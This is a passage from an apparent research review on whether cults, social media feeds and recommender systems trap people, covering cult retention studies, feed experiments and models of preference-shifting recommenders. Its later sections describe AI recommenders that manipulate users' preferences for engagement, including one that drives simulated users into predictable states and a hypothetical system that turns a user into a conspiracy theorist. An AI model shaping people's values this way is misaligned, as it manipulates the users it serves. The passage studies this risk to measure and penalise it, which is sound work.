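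Anti-cult groups had been telling parents that the church's techniques were almost irresistible and irreversible. The evidence contradicts both claims, since 90% of the workshop group went home without joining and members did leave. If 60% of joiners leave within two years at a constant rate, about 3.7% leave each month and the average stay is a little over two years. At that rate, about 6% of the original workshop group would still have been members after one year.

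The sociologist James Beckford gave a higher estimate of early departures, with about three quarters of British recruits leaving within a year. The gap may depend on when studies start to count someone as a member. Counting people who sign up at a workshop and go home a few days later raises the exit rate.

Some critics of the church thought that keeping 4% was impressive for one workshop, since only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward when he asked them to. But the comparison doesn't show that the church's methods were unusually powerful, because people who agree to a residential workshop are already more interested than most of a stadium crowd.

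Barker depended on the church for access, and opponents accused her of being its apologist. However, she reports that the psychiatrist Marc Galanter got very similar results from 104 potential converts in the United States. She later found that a large majority of the first generation raised in the church had left it too, so even long exposure from childhood did not usually make membership permanent.

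### Committed members and people who left

Galanter's results for committed members were quite different. In *"Moonies" get married* (1986), he followed up 305 members who had been engaged to partners chosen by Moon. Three years later, 95% were still active in the church and 85% had married those partners.

The 305 engaged members left at a rate of about 1.7% a year, against 37% a year for the people who joined after Barker's workshops. At the newcomers' rate, about 77 of the 305 would have remained, but about 290 did. Selection could explain the difference, because the engaged members had already stayed for a long time and accepted an arranged match, and anyone inclined to leave had had plenty of chances to do so. The church might also have strengthened its hold on people over time.

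The mover-stayer model shows that this selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose that 30 of every 100 joiners will never leave, and that each of the other 70 has a 62% chance of leaving each year. After two years 40 remain, as in Barker's study. After five years nearly everyone still in the group is a stayer, and 98% of those remaining are still there three years later, even though no one has become less likely to leave. Galanter's figure is therefore compatible with members gradually becoming trapped, but it isn't evidence that this happens.

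An earlier study, *The "Moonies"* (1979), gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members. They scored lower on psychological well-being than people of the same age and sex, but remembered being in more distress before they converted. Both could be true if distressed people were more likely to join and the church helped them somewhat. Converts may also remember their old lives as worse than they were because they see their conversion as a rescue.

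In the later study, members still had lower well-being than the general population, and those who deviated from the church's expectations were more distressed than other members. Galanter's analysis suggested that close ties within the group offset the strain of the unusual marriages. A member could sincerely say that the group made them feel better even when some of the strain came from its own demands.

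Galanter also studied 66 people who had left. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), 36% reported serious emotional problems after leaving, but after an average of 3.8 years the group seemed to have settled into stable lives. Most still felt considerable loyalty to the church and its beliefs.

This last finding means that the number of exits depends on how the state is defined. All 66 had left active membership, but many had not given up the movement's values, or at least not completely. Someone who closes a chatbot account may likewise keep the convictions they formed while using it, so the rates at which people leave a product and abandon a worldview need to be measured separately.

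### Brainwashing and the cost of leaving

Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* traces the popular version of brainwashing theory to accounts of Soviet purge trials and Chinese treatment of prisoners in the Korean War. According to this version, religious movements used the same techniques on young Westerners, who were almost helpless against them. The sociologist Thomas Robbins objected that religious movements lack a state's coercive powers and seem to have substantial voluntary turnover. Barker's 1986 review lists David Bromley and several other sociologists among the theory's critics.

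Benjamin Zablocki, also a sociologist, tried to save the concept of brainwashing by using it to explain why members stay rather than why they join. He set out the idea in *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) and defended it at length in Zablocki (2005). His theory assumes that charismatic groups attract recruits easily by ordinary means. It holds that some of these groups then put some members through a process that strips away their old identity, ties them closely to the group and ends in a symbolic rebirth. During the process, members confess constantly, and leaders alternate between harshness and affection. According to the theory, members who complete it obey without supervision and find the thought of leaving much more painful than before.

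Zablocki calls this pain the exit cost, and defines it as the subjective cost to a person thinking of leaving. In principle, it equals the smallest bribe that would get the person to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has a lower exit cost than someone who would refuse anything below $1,000,000. To test the theory, a researcher would measure each member's exit cost before and after the process to see whether it rose. Zablocki admits that spiritual and emotional costs are harder to price than material ones, but argues that psychologists already measure self-esteem and prejudice with questionnaires.

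Zablocki's critic Dick Anthony proposed a simpler test. If some groups trap people, those groups should lose fewer members than others. Anthony noted that Zablocki had acknowledged having no evidence that they do. Zablocki replied that turnover is the wrong measure, because many organisations lose most of their recruits and still have a stable, highly committed core.

Zablocki is right that a group that loses 96% of the people who attend its workshops might still hold the other 4% very firmly. High turnover does refute the claim that the church could trap almost anyone. But Zablocki's reply also means that no turnover figure can count against his theory, so the theory depends entirely on measurements of individual exit costs. Without them, nobody can tell whether the group produced the commitment of those who stayed or whether they were committed from the start.

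People may also find it hard to leave for innocent reasons, such as a parent's attachment to a child. Zablocki himself calls brainwashing an ethically neutral process and compares its stress to that of courtship. The size of the bribe someone would need to leave cannot show whether they are trapped, but their reasons for needing that much might.

The bribe a member would need to leave equals the value of life in the group, minus the value of life outside, plus any penalty for leaving. Suppose two members would each need $100,000. The first values life in the group at $150,000 and life outside at $50,000, and faces no penalty. The second values life in the group at only $40,000, has lost touch with everyone outside and values life there at nothing, and fears a penalty worth $60,000, such as damnation or the loss of every friend. Only the second would leave if the penalty disappeared and the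 value of life outside rose to $50,000.

### Bounded choice

A person might also stay because leaving no longer seems to be an option. Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, developed this idea by comparing two groups and applied it to Heaven's Gate. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, including their leader Marshall Applewhite, killed themselves in California in March 1997.

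Lalich describes a "self-sealing system", in which a leader's authority, a belief that explains everything, formal rules and pressure from other members reinforce one another, and no outside evidence can count against the group's beliefs. Some members then reach what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called personal closure, when they stop considering other ideas and cannot imagine life outside the group. In this state, which Lalich calls bounded choice, they still reason and make choices, but the group has determined which options they consider.

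The way Heaven's Gate came to accept suicide shows how the process works. Members joined to escape death, believing that a spaceship would take them, alive, to a physical place called the Next Level. Over the years they learned to see the human body as a "vehicle" and to believe that they had never been human themselves. By 1994, a poster warned that they might have to shed their bodies to get there. When Applewhite, who seems to have believed he was dying, decided to go, one follower wrote that nothing was left on Earth for them once he had gone. Going with him was reasonable if their premises were true.

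If surveyed shortly before they died, these members would probably have said they were content, even eager. Lalich thinks they were ecstatic at finally being able to leave Earth. Asking whether they endorsed their own wishes would have added nothing, because the group had trained them to want this.

However, Heaven's Gate also lost most of its early followers. After the leaders imposed strict rules in 1976, the group quickly shrank by half or more, and sceptics kept leaving or were expelled. Lalich argues that the pressure to conform became more effective as resistance dwindled. Her account combines selection with a real change in the people who stayed, and one group's history can't show how much each contributed. Robert Balch and David Taylor had studied the group since the mid-1970s, but it became widely known only through the suicides. A similar group that quietly broke up would have attracted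 much less attention.

The weakness of bounded choice theory is that everyone reasons from premises they rarely question. A devout nun or a committed revolutionary may also find another life hard to imagine. The theory is more informative when the group has removed the alternatives, for example by forbidding contact with critics, than when a member has considered and rejected them.

### What came before leaving

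Stuart Wright's *Leaving Cults* (1987) compared 45 people who had left three movements voluntarily with 45 who were still members. The movements were the Unification Church, Hare Krishna and the Children of God. Wright interviewed each person for one to two hours and identified five factors that could lead to an exit:

- a break in the member's isolation from the outside world
- a close relationship with one person that competed with loyalty to the group
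- fading hope that the group would soon transform the world
- a group that no longer met the member's need for close, family-like ties
- leaders whose conduct contradicted their ideals

A relationship with another member could compete with the church, since couples who fell in love tended to leave. Moon's practice of choosing members' spouses may have removed this reason to leave by making marriage a tie to the church.

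Arthur Dole's review of the book (1991) criticised its methods. Wright found leavers by advertising on college campuses and asking them to suggest others, and found current members through the movements themselves. He didn't report how long ago the leavers had left. Dole, who believed that brainwashing was real, also picked out remarks that Wright had treated as less important. Former members recalled being told that anyone who left was spiritually dead or would lose their salvation. They left anyway, so a penalty for leaving can be severe without making a state absorbing.

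Former members in a very different sample gave similar reasons for leaving. *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (Chambers, Langone and colleagues, 1994) reports a survey of 308 former members of 101 groups, reached mostly through organisations that warn people about cults. The respondents had belonged for an average of nearly seven years, and 60% had left without formal help. They rated possible reasons from 1 (very important) to 5. Realising that the group was manipulating them averaged 1.59, a disillusioning experience with a leader 1.65, feeling abused or exploited 1.73, and time away from the group 1.98.

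The two samples have opposite biases, so their agreement makes it more likely that disillusionment with leaders and time outside the group lead people to leave. Neither sample shows how often the same events happen to people who stay. If most members eventually discover a leader's hypocrisy and few of them leave, the discovery is a poor predictor of exit, even if nearly every leaver mentions it.

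### Deprogramming and memory

Deprogrammers kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith, and some charged tens of thousands of dollars. Barker argues that deprogramming often backfired. Members were more likely than not to leave on their own, but many whom deprogrammers seized went back to the movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents.

People whose deprogramming succeeded gave much more negative accounts of the movements than people who left of their own accord. Barker's review cites work by Trudy Solomon, Beckford, Wright and others that found this difference. In Galanter's sample, the deprogrammed former members also had more negative views, and had coerced others into leaving. In *Member versus Ex-member Profiles*, Lewis revisits surveys from the 1980s in which former members' hostility to their old group was closely correlated with how much contact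 they had had with the anti-cult movement. Former members of two other groups he studied later were generally positive.

Solomon argued that the anti-cult movement gave former members new people to agree with, and therefore a new way to interpret their past. Her critics answered that people with bad experiences would be more likely to seek out anti-cult organisations. That explanation applies less to members who were kidnapped, because their families made the decision. But a study of deprogrammed former members leaves out everyone who went back to the church. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979) studied 50 members and former members, including some who had returned. Those who returned differed from those who stayed out in several ways, including how long they had belonged and how they saw the attempt to remove them.

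People who left unaided are also biased witnesses, and may play down what happened because they feel foolish or still have friends inside. Current members have reasons to praise the group, and Barker notes that most people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time. The reasons people give years later for having stayed therefore depend a good deal on whom they have talked to since. Even a diary from the time would reflect what the group encouraged them to write.

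### Scales of control and abuse

Questionnaires might provide more consistent evidence than these conflicting stories. Chambers and colleagues gave 308 respondents 112 statements about how their group had operated. They then chose 28 of the statements using factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike. These 28 form four seven-item subscales, for compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Total scores run from 28 to 140.

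| Subscale | Cronbach's alpha | Mean score, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.81 | 29.3 |
| Exploitation | 0.75 | 23.0 |
| Mind control | 0.70 | 31.6 |
| Anxious dependency | 0.72 | 26.5 |

Cronbach's alpha is higher when people answer related questions more consistently. These values are adequate for research, but they do not show that the answers are true. Everyone in the sample had left a group, most had contacted anti-cult organisations, and only about 35% of the questionnaires came back. One of the mind-control items asks whether the group used mind control, so it partly measures whether respondents accept that theory. The average on this subscale is also very close to the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish bad groups from worse ones.

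The best early evidence of validity came from a master's thesis that Chambers and colleagues describe. Former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people called a cult, rated their group much higher on all four subscales than former members of a mainstream Christian student group rated theirs. The scale can therefore distinguish between groups whose reputations already differ. It is less clear whether it could identify a controlling group that nobody suspected, and Chambers and colleagues called for tests on current members and on ordinary groups.

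Later researchers haven't settled what to measure. *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* describes a newer questionnaire, completed by 138 people who identified themselves as former members of abusive groups. Their answers yielded one common factor, whereas the earlier scale had four. Scores correlated with an existing measure of group abuse, but this could be because the same people filled in both questionnaires and interpreted their past the same way in each. Rodríguez-Carballeira (2015) acknowledged that there was no strong scientific consensus on what defines psychological abuse in groups. In *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration*, Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira (2023) instead developed a scale for the abuse that group members commit.

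A more basic problem with using the scales to detect an absorbing state is that they rely on former members to describe the group they left. A useful detector would have to score current members, and those with high scores would have to leave less often than equally committed members with low scores.

### What an outsider can observe

Some of the individual questions are more useful than the total scores because an outsider can check the answers. The 1994 scale includes questions about whether members live together, whether they must consult leaders about decisions, and whether the group teaches that leaving means damnation. Other questions in the original survey covered giving assets to the group and avoiding family and friends. Contented and frightened members should give the same answers to most of these questions, since they concern the group's rules and the member's circumstances.

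Researchers can measure isolation by how many people outside the group a member sees, how often, and whether they can talk in private. How hard it would be to leave depends on who owns the member's home, whether they have savings or a way to earn a living, and what happened to the last few people who left. Leaving is probably easy if former members still come to dinner, but it is hard if their friends in the group no longer speak to them, even for a member who has never thought about leaving and would say that nothing is keeping them there.

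Neither measure proves that someone is trapped. Monks and nuns often give up property and see little of their families, and many of them chose that life after long reflection. Changes over time are more informative, especially if the group caused them. A member who had twenty friends outside the group when they joined and now has two has lost much of what Wright's leavers relied on to get out, whether or not they miss those friends.

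A chatbot doesn't own its user's home or threaten damnation, so the difficulty of leaving it would have to come mostly from losing the companion and from the user's other relationships having weakened. The user's messages may show some of this, for instance if they mention fewer people each month. But people also stop mentioning friends for ordinary reasons, such as using the chatbot mainly for work, and counting names in a chat log gives much weaker evidence of isolation than visiting a commune does.

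## Video and news feeds: experiments on whether recommendations trap users

Researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds, the streams of posts or videos that a recommender system chooses for each user. Barker and Galanter could not randomly assign people to join the Unification Church, so they could not fully separate the church's influence from the kind of person who joined. Researchers have now changed the feeds or recommendations of more than 20,000 people and measured their opinions afterwards. Most of these experiments are about politics, and opinions on issues like the minimum wage are narrower than values, but no other evidence on adaptive systems is as well controlled.

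### Supply, choice and preference

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the century. The feared process is a loop in which someone watches a political video, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more like it, and the person's views harden until they want nothing else.

Tracking Exposed's *FilterTube* distinguishes filter bubbles, which personalisation produces, from echo chambers, which users produce themselves by sharing only what fits their group's interests or ideology. In a rabbit hole, the recommendations also become more extreme over time.

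The loop involves what the system offers, what the user picks, and whether the user's preferences change. Many studies measure only what the system offers. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks they collected more than 280,000 recommendations and found that the two kinds of account received systematically different political material. Because no real users were involved, the study cannot show whether such material changes anyone's mind.

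Recommendation systems may not even offer users what they like. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, that found the feed tends to promote posts that make people angry. Reactions, especially replies, make these posts more visible, so a user who argues with a post can help spread it.

People's choices can also change while their preferences stay the same. If three of every four videos on offer lean left, someone who chooses at random will watch left-leaning videos three-quarters of the time. A one-sided viewing history is evidence of a changed preference only if the person would now choose differently when offered the same videos.

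### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts, or bots, to separate a user's taste from the effect of the recommendations. They extracted sequences of 120 YouTube videos from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Four bots then watched the first 60 videos of one person's sequence, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

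After that, one bot watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a fixed rule: one always played the top video in the sidebar, one played a random sidebar video, and one played a random video from the homepage. The difference between what the first bot watched and what the others watched estimates how the person's own choices differed from what they would have watched by following recommendations alone.

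Only about 1% of the sequences consisted mostly of far-right news, so the researchers deliberately included many of them. Of the 125 people whose histories they used, 93 were far-right viewers and 32 watched almost entirely centrist material.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied real people. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, who were choosing more extreme videos than YouTube would have recommended. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

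Earlier research had found that people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them. To test whether recommendations were responsible, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots repeat these bursts. The recommendations that followed were more moderate than what the people watched next, so the bursts seem to have reflected a change in the person's interests that the recommender did not cause.

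A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations adjust after a user stops watching far-right videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. After roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those for a centrist with no far-right history. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

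At the experiment's average of just under four minutes a video, 30 videos take a little under two hours. Someone who watched 140 videos, the minimum for inclusion in the study, over the 15 months of browsing records would need more than three months to watch 30. A user can also leave at once by clearing the account's watch history, which, according to the study's 2023 preprint, reset recommendations to something like those for an anonymous visitor.

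The researchers programmed the bots to switch to centrist videos, so the experiment did not measure how often people change what they watch. It does show that YouTube's recommendations soon adjust when a person's viewing changes. The exit rate is the chance that a person tries to leave multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and this study measured something close to the chance of success.

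The results also apply to only one version of YouTube. The company changed its algorithm in 2019, and said the change cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment on the older version. The researchers compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they acknowledge that the system might respond differently at a normal pace.

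### Slanted recommendations for real viewers

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, studied people instead of bots. They built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three of their four studies, participants saw an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from a menu of four, watching up to five videos. Some got balanced menus, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others got slanted menus, in which three of the four videos agreed with the one they had just seen. The four studies recruited 8,883 people, and the average viewing session lasted 23 minutes.

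With slanted menus instead of balanced ones, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Random picking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in the menus is enough to explain both results. In every condition, people also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, which shows they had tastes of their own.

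Slanted menus hardly changed participants' opinions. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their studies were large enough to reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from the third study, where slanted menus moved opinions in the conservative direction, by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

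The null results are unlikely to be due to an insensitive questionnaire, because the opening video alone sometimes shifted moderates' opinions by two or three times the smallest menu effect the studies could reliably detect. The fourth study tested the rabbit-hole effect directly by showing people a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating series had no more effect than the constant one.

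Twenty-three minutes of exposure is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median of 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is still very short compared with years of daily use. The recommendations also did not adapt to each person's past viewing, so the experiment left out part of the feedback loop that critics worry about.

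### Changing the feed on Facebook, Instagram and X

Longer experiments began with the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academics to change people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one (newest posts first) for three months. People saw different content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarisation.

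These results were reassuring, but a chronological feed changes many things at once and may remove some harmful posts while adding others. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted only posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. They wrote a browser extension that reordered users' feeds on X without the company's help. A language model identified the targeted posts, and the extension moved them down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

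The experiment lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline without changes, and 1,256 people completed it. They rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

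Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. But the final survey was the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Changes in anger and sadness, which participants reported while scrolling, had already disappeared by then. The effect on warmth can't keep growing at the same pace. If every week of extra hostile posts lowered warmth by another 2.48 degrees, someone who started at 25 would reach zero in about ten weeks.

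A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 users to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted posts that appealed to both parties or added news from reliable sources.

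Together, the five alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party relative to one's own, by 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees. The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

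Stray and colleagues suspect the effect had levelled off by the end, because people usually finish adjusting to a platform change within about three months. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones.

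### People who had already used the feed for years

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that they recruited existing users, so a null result could mean either that the feed has no influence or that its influence is already permanent. Suppose years of algorithmic feeds have pushed 30% of users into a state they cannot leave. Random assignment would put about the same share of these users in the treatment and control groups. Researchers would then switch off the algorithm for the treatment group, find no difference between the groups, and conclude that the algorithm is harmless.

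One way to distinguish them is to switch the algorithm on for people who have not been using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that did this. At the start, 24% of participants were using X's chronological feed and the rest were using the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

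| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Share of followed accounts that belong to conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off did not move long-term users a similar distance in the other direction, which suggests the influence is not easy to reverse.

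The accounts people followed may explain why. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so their posts would still appear after the algorithm was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched.

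This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a state that is easier to enter than to leave. However, the experiment switched the algorithm on for one group and off for a different group. The first group had chosen the chronological feed, and were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that chronological users might also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for new users, switch it off again, and keep surveying them.

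Seven weeks is also too short to distinguish a permanent effect from one that fades slowly. Suppose long-term users had already accumulated the same 0.12 shift. The estimate for switching the algorithm off was precise enough to rule out a full reversal, but about a fifth of the shift could have faded undetected. At that pace, half the shift would be gone in about five months. The result is therefore compatible with an absorbing state, a near-absorbing one, or opinions that would recover within a year or two.

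Other experiments show that people's attitudes can still change after long exposure. Participants in the studies by Piccardi and by Stray were also existing users, and their feelings about the other party changed when their feeds did. The browser extensions in those studies could push down or replace posts even from accounts that people followed, whereas switching to a chronological feed left those accounts in place. The effect that persisted on X may therefore have come partly from the accounts users followed, which they can edit, and only partly from a change in the users themselves. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is also why experiments in which people stop using Facebook altogether have found some political effects.

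The evidence on heavy users is thinner. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Muhammad Haroon and others with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news led them to watch more of it but did not detectably change their attitudes. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the Meta experiments, because the users might have had stable opinions all along or been stuck.

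According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may lead people to like them. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

### Small groups, slow changes and shared effects

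The null results do rule out some strong claims. Liu and colleagues would have detected an effect if one-sided recommendations quickly radicalised most of the people who saw them. The bot experiments also contradict the idea that recent versions of YouTube steadily push the average viewer towards extremes.

An average can still hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that slanted recommendations moved 2% of viewers halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and had no effect on anyone else. The average shift would be 0.01 of the scale, half the smallest effect their studies could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, political interest, education or YouTube use, but say they cannot exclude a small, highly susceptible group. Their studies nearly exhausted the supply of suitable online participants, so a larger version may not be practical. It would be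 more efficient to look for such a group by following people who show early signs of a large change.

A feed might also change users' values too slowly for any of these experiments to detect, for example over five years. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current issues but none on partisanship, and a summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

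Randomized experiments also miss any effect that reaches both groups. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn what kinds of posts spread when feeds rank by engagement, which gradually changes what everyone can read. A user with a chronological feed still sees posts by people who learned to write for the algorithm. If this made a whole population's views more alike or more hostile, a comparison between two groups on the same platform would show little difference. To detect it, researchers would have to compare whole platforms or countries, or model how users and recommenders change each other over time.

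## Mathematical models of recommenders that change preferences

A recommender can push people into a state they never leave, even if nobody designed it to. This can happen whenever the system learns from people's choices and those choices also change what people want. Experiments on real feeds have lasted six months at most, so researchers use mathematical models to study the long-run effects of this feedback loop. A model can show which assumptions lead to such a state and what would let people leave it, but it can't prove that real people fit those assumptions.

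### Degenerate feedback loops

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item by a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. In the paper's simulations, the user clicks on a recommended item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so a neutral user clicks half the time. Each time the system shows the item, μ rises by a small amount δ if the user clicks and falls by δ if the user ignores it. Interest in items that the system doesn't show stays the same.

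If p is the chance of a click, the user's interest in an item changes by an average of δ(2p − 1) each time it is shown. When δ is positive, interest rises if the user already likes the item and falls if they don't, so mild tastes become strong ones.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They measure this distance as the square root of the sum of squared changes in interest across all items. Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may later fall back below it. Under strong degeneracy, the distance tends to infinity, so it eventually stays above any given limit.

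Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling further when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each step is limited in size, and that the average change is at least some fixed amount upwards when interest is very high and downwards when it is very low. Both results assume that the system keeps showing the item forever.

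With this update rule, a user's drift becomes almost irreversible long before their behaviour looks extreme. For example, a user whose interest in an item is 0.3 clicks on it 57% of the time, which looks like a mild preference. If the item's δ is 0.01, the largest value in the simulations, and the system keeps showing it, the chance that the user's interest ever falls back to zero is only about 0.3%. After roughly 400 more showings, the user will typically click 88% of the time.

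The simulations compared five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. With four of them, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still drifted, but much more slowly. Adding a little randomness to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly made things worse, because it sometimes uncovered items that reinforced themselves even faster. The best remedy was to keep adding new items, so that the system didn't show any one item indefinitely.

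These results depend on how clicks are assumed to affect interest. If δ is negative, each click makes the user a little more bored with the item, and interest is pulled back towards zero. δ was negative for about half the items in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item goes to infinity, but these items don't meet their condition for strong degeneracy. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe a real user's interests directly, so experiments are needed to determine whether δ is positive for political videos or companion chatbots.

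### Predicting a shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning the rule for preference change from a platform's records rather than writing it by hand, to predict how a new policy would change people's preferences before anyone uses it.

The records show what each person saw and what they chose. The researchers assume that people are more likely to choose items that match their preferences. They train a neural network to infer, from a person's history, the preferences that best explain the next choice. To test a new policy, they simulate a recommendation and the person's response, add both to the history, and repeat.

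A predicted shift may be acceptable, so the method also needs a baseline of "safe" shifts. Carroll and colleagues suggest two. One is the person's initial preferences, which they call very crude because it treats all change as suspect. The other is the preferences the person would have developed with random recommendations, as a stand-in for having no recommender. They then measure how much less the items the person chose would have been worth to them under the baseline preferences. A large difference means the policy deserves investigation.

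They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The table shows how much these users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
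| Long-term, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best if it is evaluated only by users' current preferences. It achieved this by driving users to one region of the circle, where they were more predictable. Users would not have valued the result under their initial preferences or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30%.

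These figures come from a version of the test in which the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed. With the learned model, the penalised recommender's estimated score was still higher than the unpenalised one's. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score (7.17 against a true value of 3.36), while its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). This error is worrying because it makes the most manipulative policy look safer than it is.

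The researchers had also built the attractive regions into the simulation, so the test shows that the method can find such regions when they exist, but not that real feeds contain them. No test of the full method on real users seems to have appeared since. The closest is *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), which trained simulated users on YouTube Music records and checked them against real data. But it aimed to improve how the service asks people about their tastes, and did not measure whether recommendations changed those tastes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit experiments on real users.

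Real users' choices may also not follow from their preferences in the way the models assume. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which almost half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to influence later recommendations. In the recorded data, a user who skips an enjoyable gossip video to avoid getting more of them looks uninterested in such videos.

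### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues introduced the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) using the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward function that scores each move. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total score. An ordinary process has only one reward function, so what counts as good never changes.

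A dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of cognitive states to an ordinary MDP. Each θ in Θ represents everything about a person that affects how they judge the system's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next external state and the next θ, so an action can change both the world and how the person judges the system's actions.

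Bob has two cognitive states, and nothing else in his world changes.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score from natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Score from influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |
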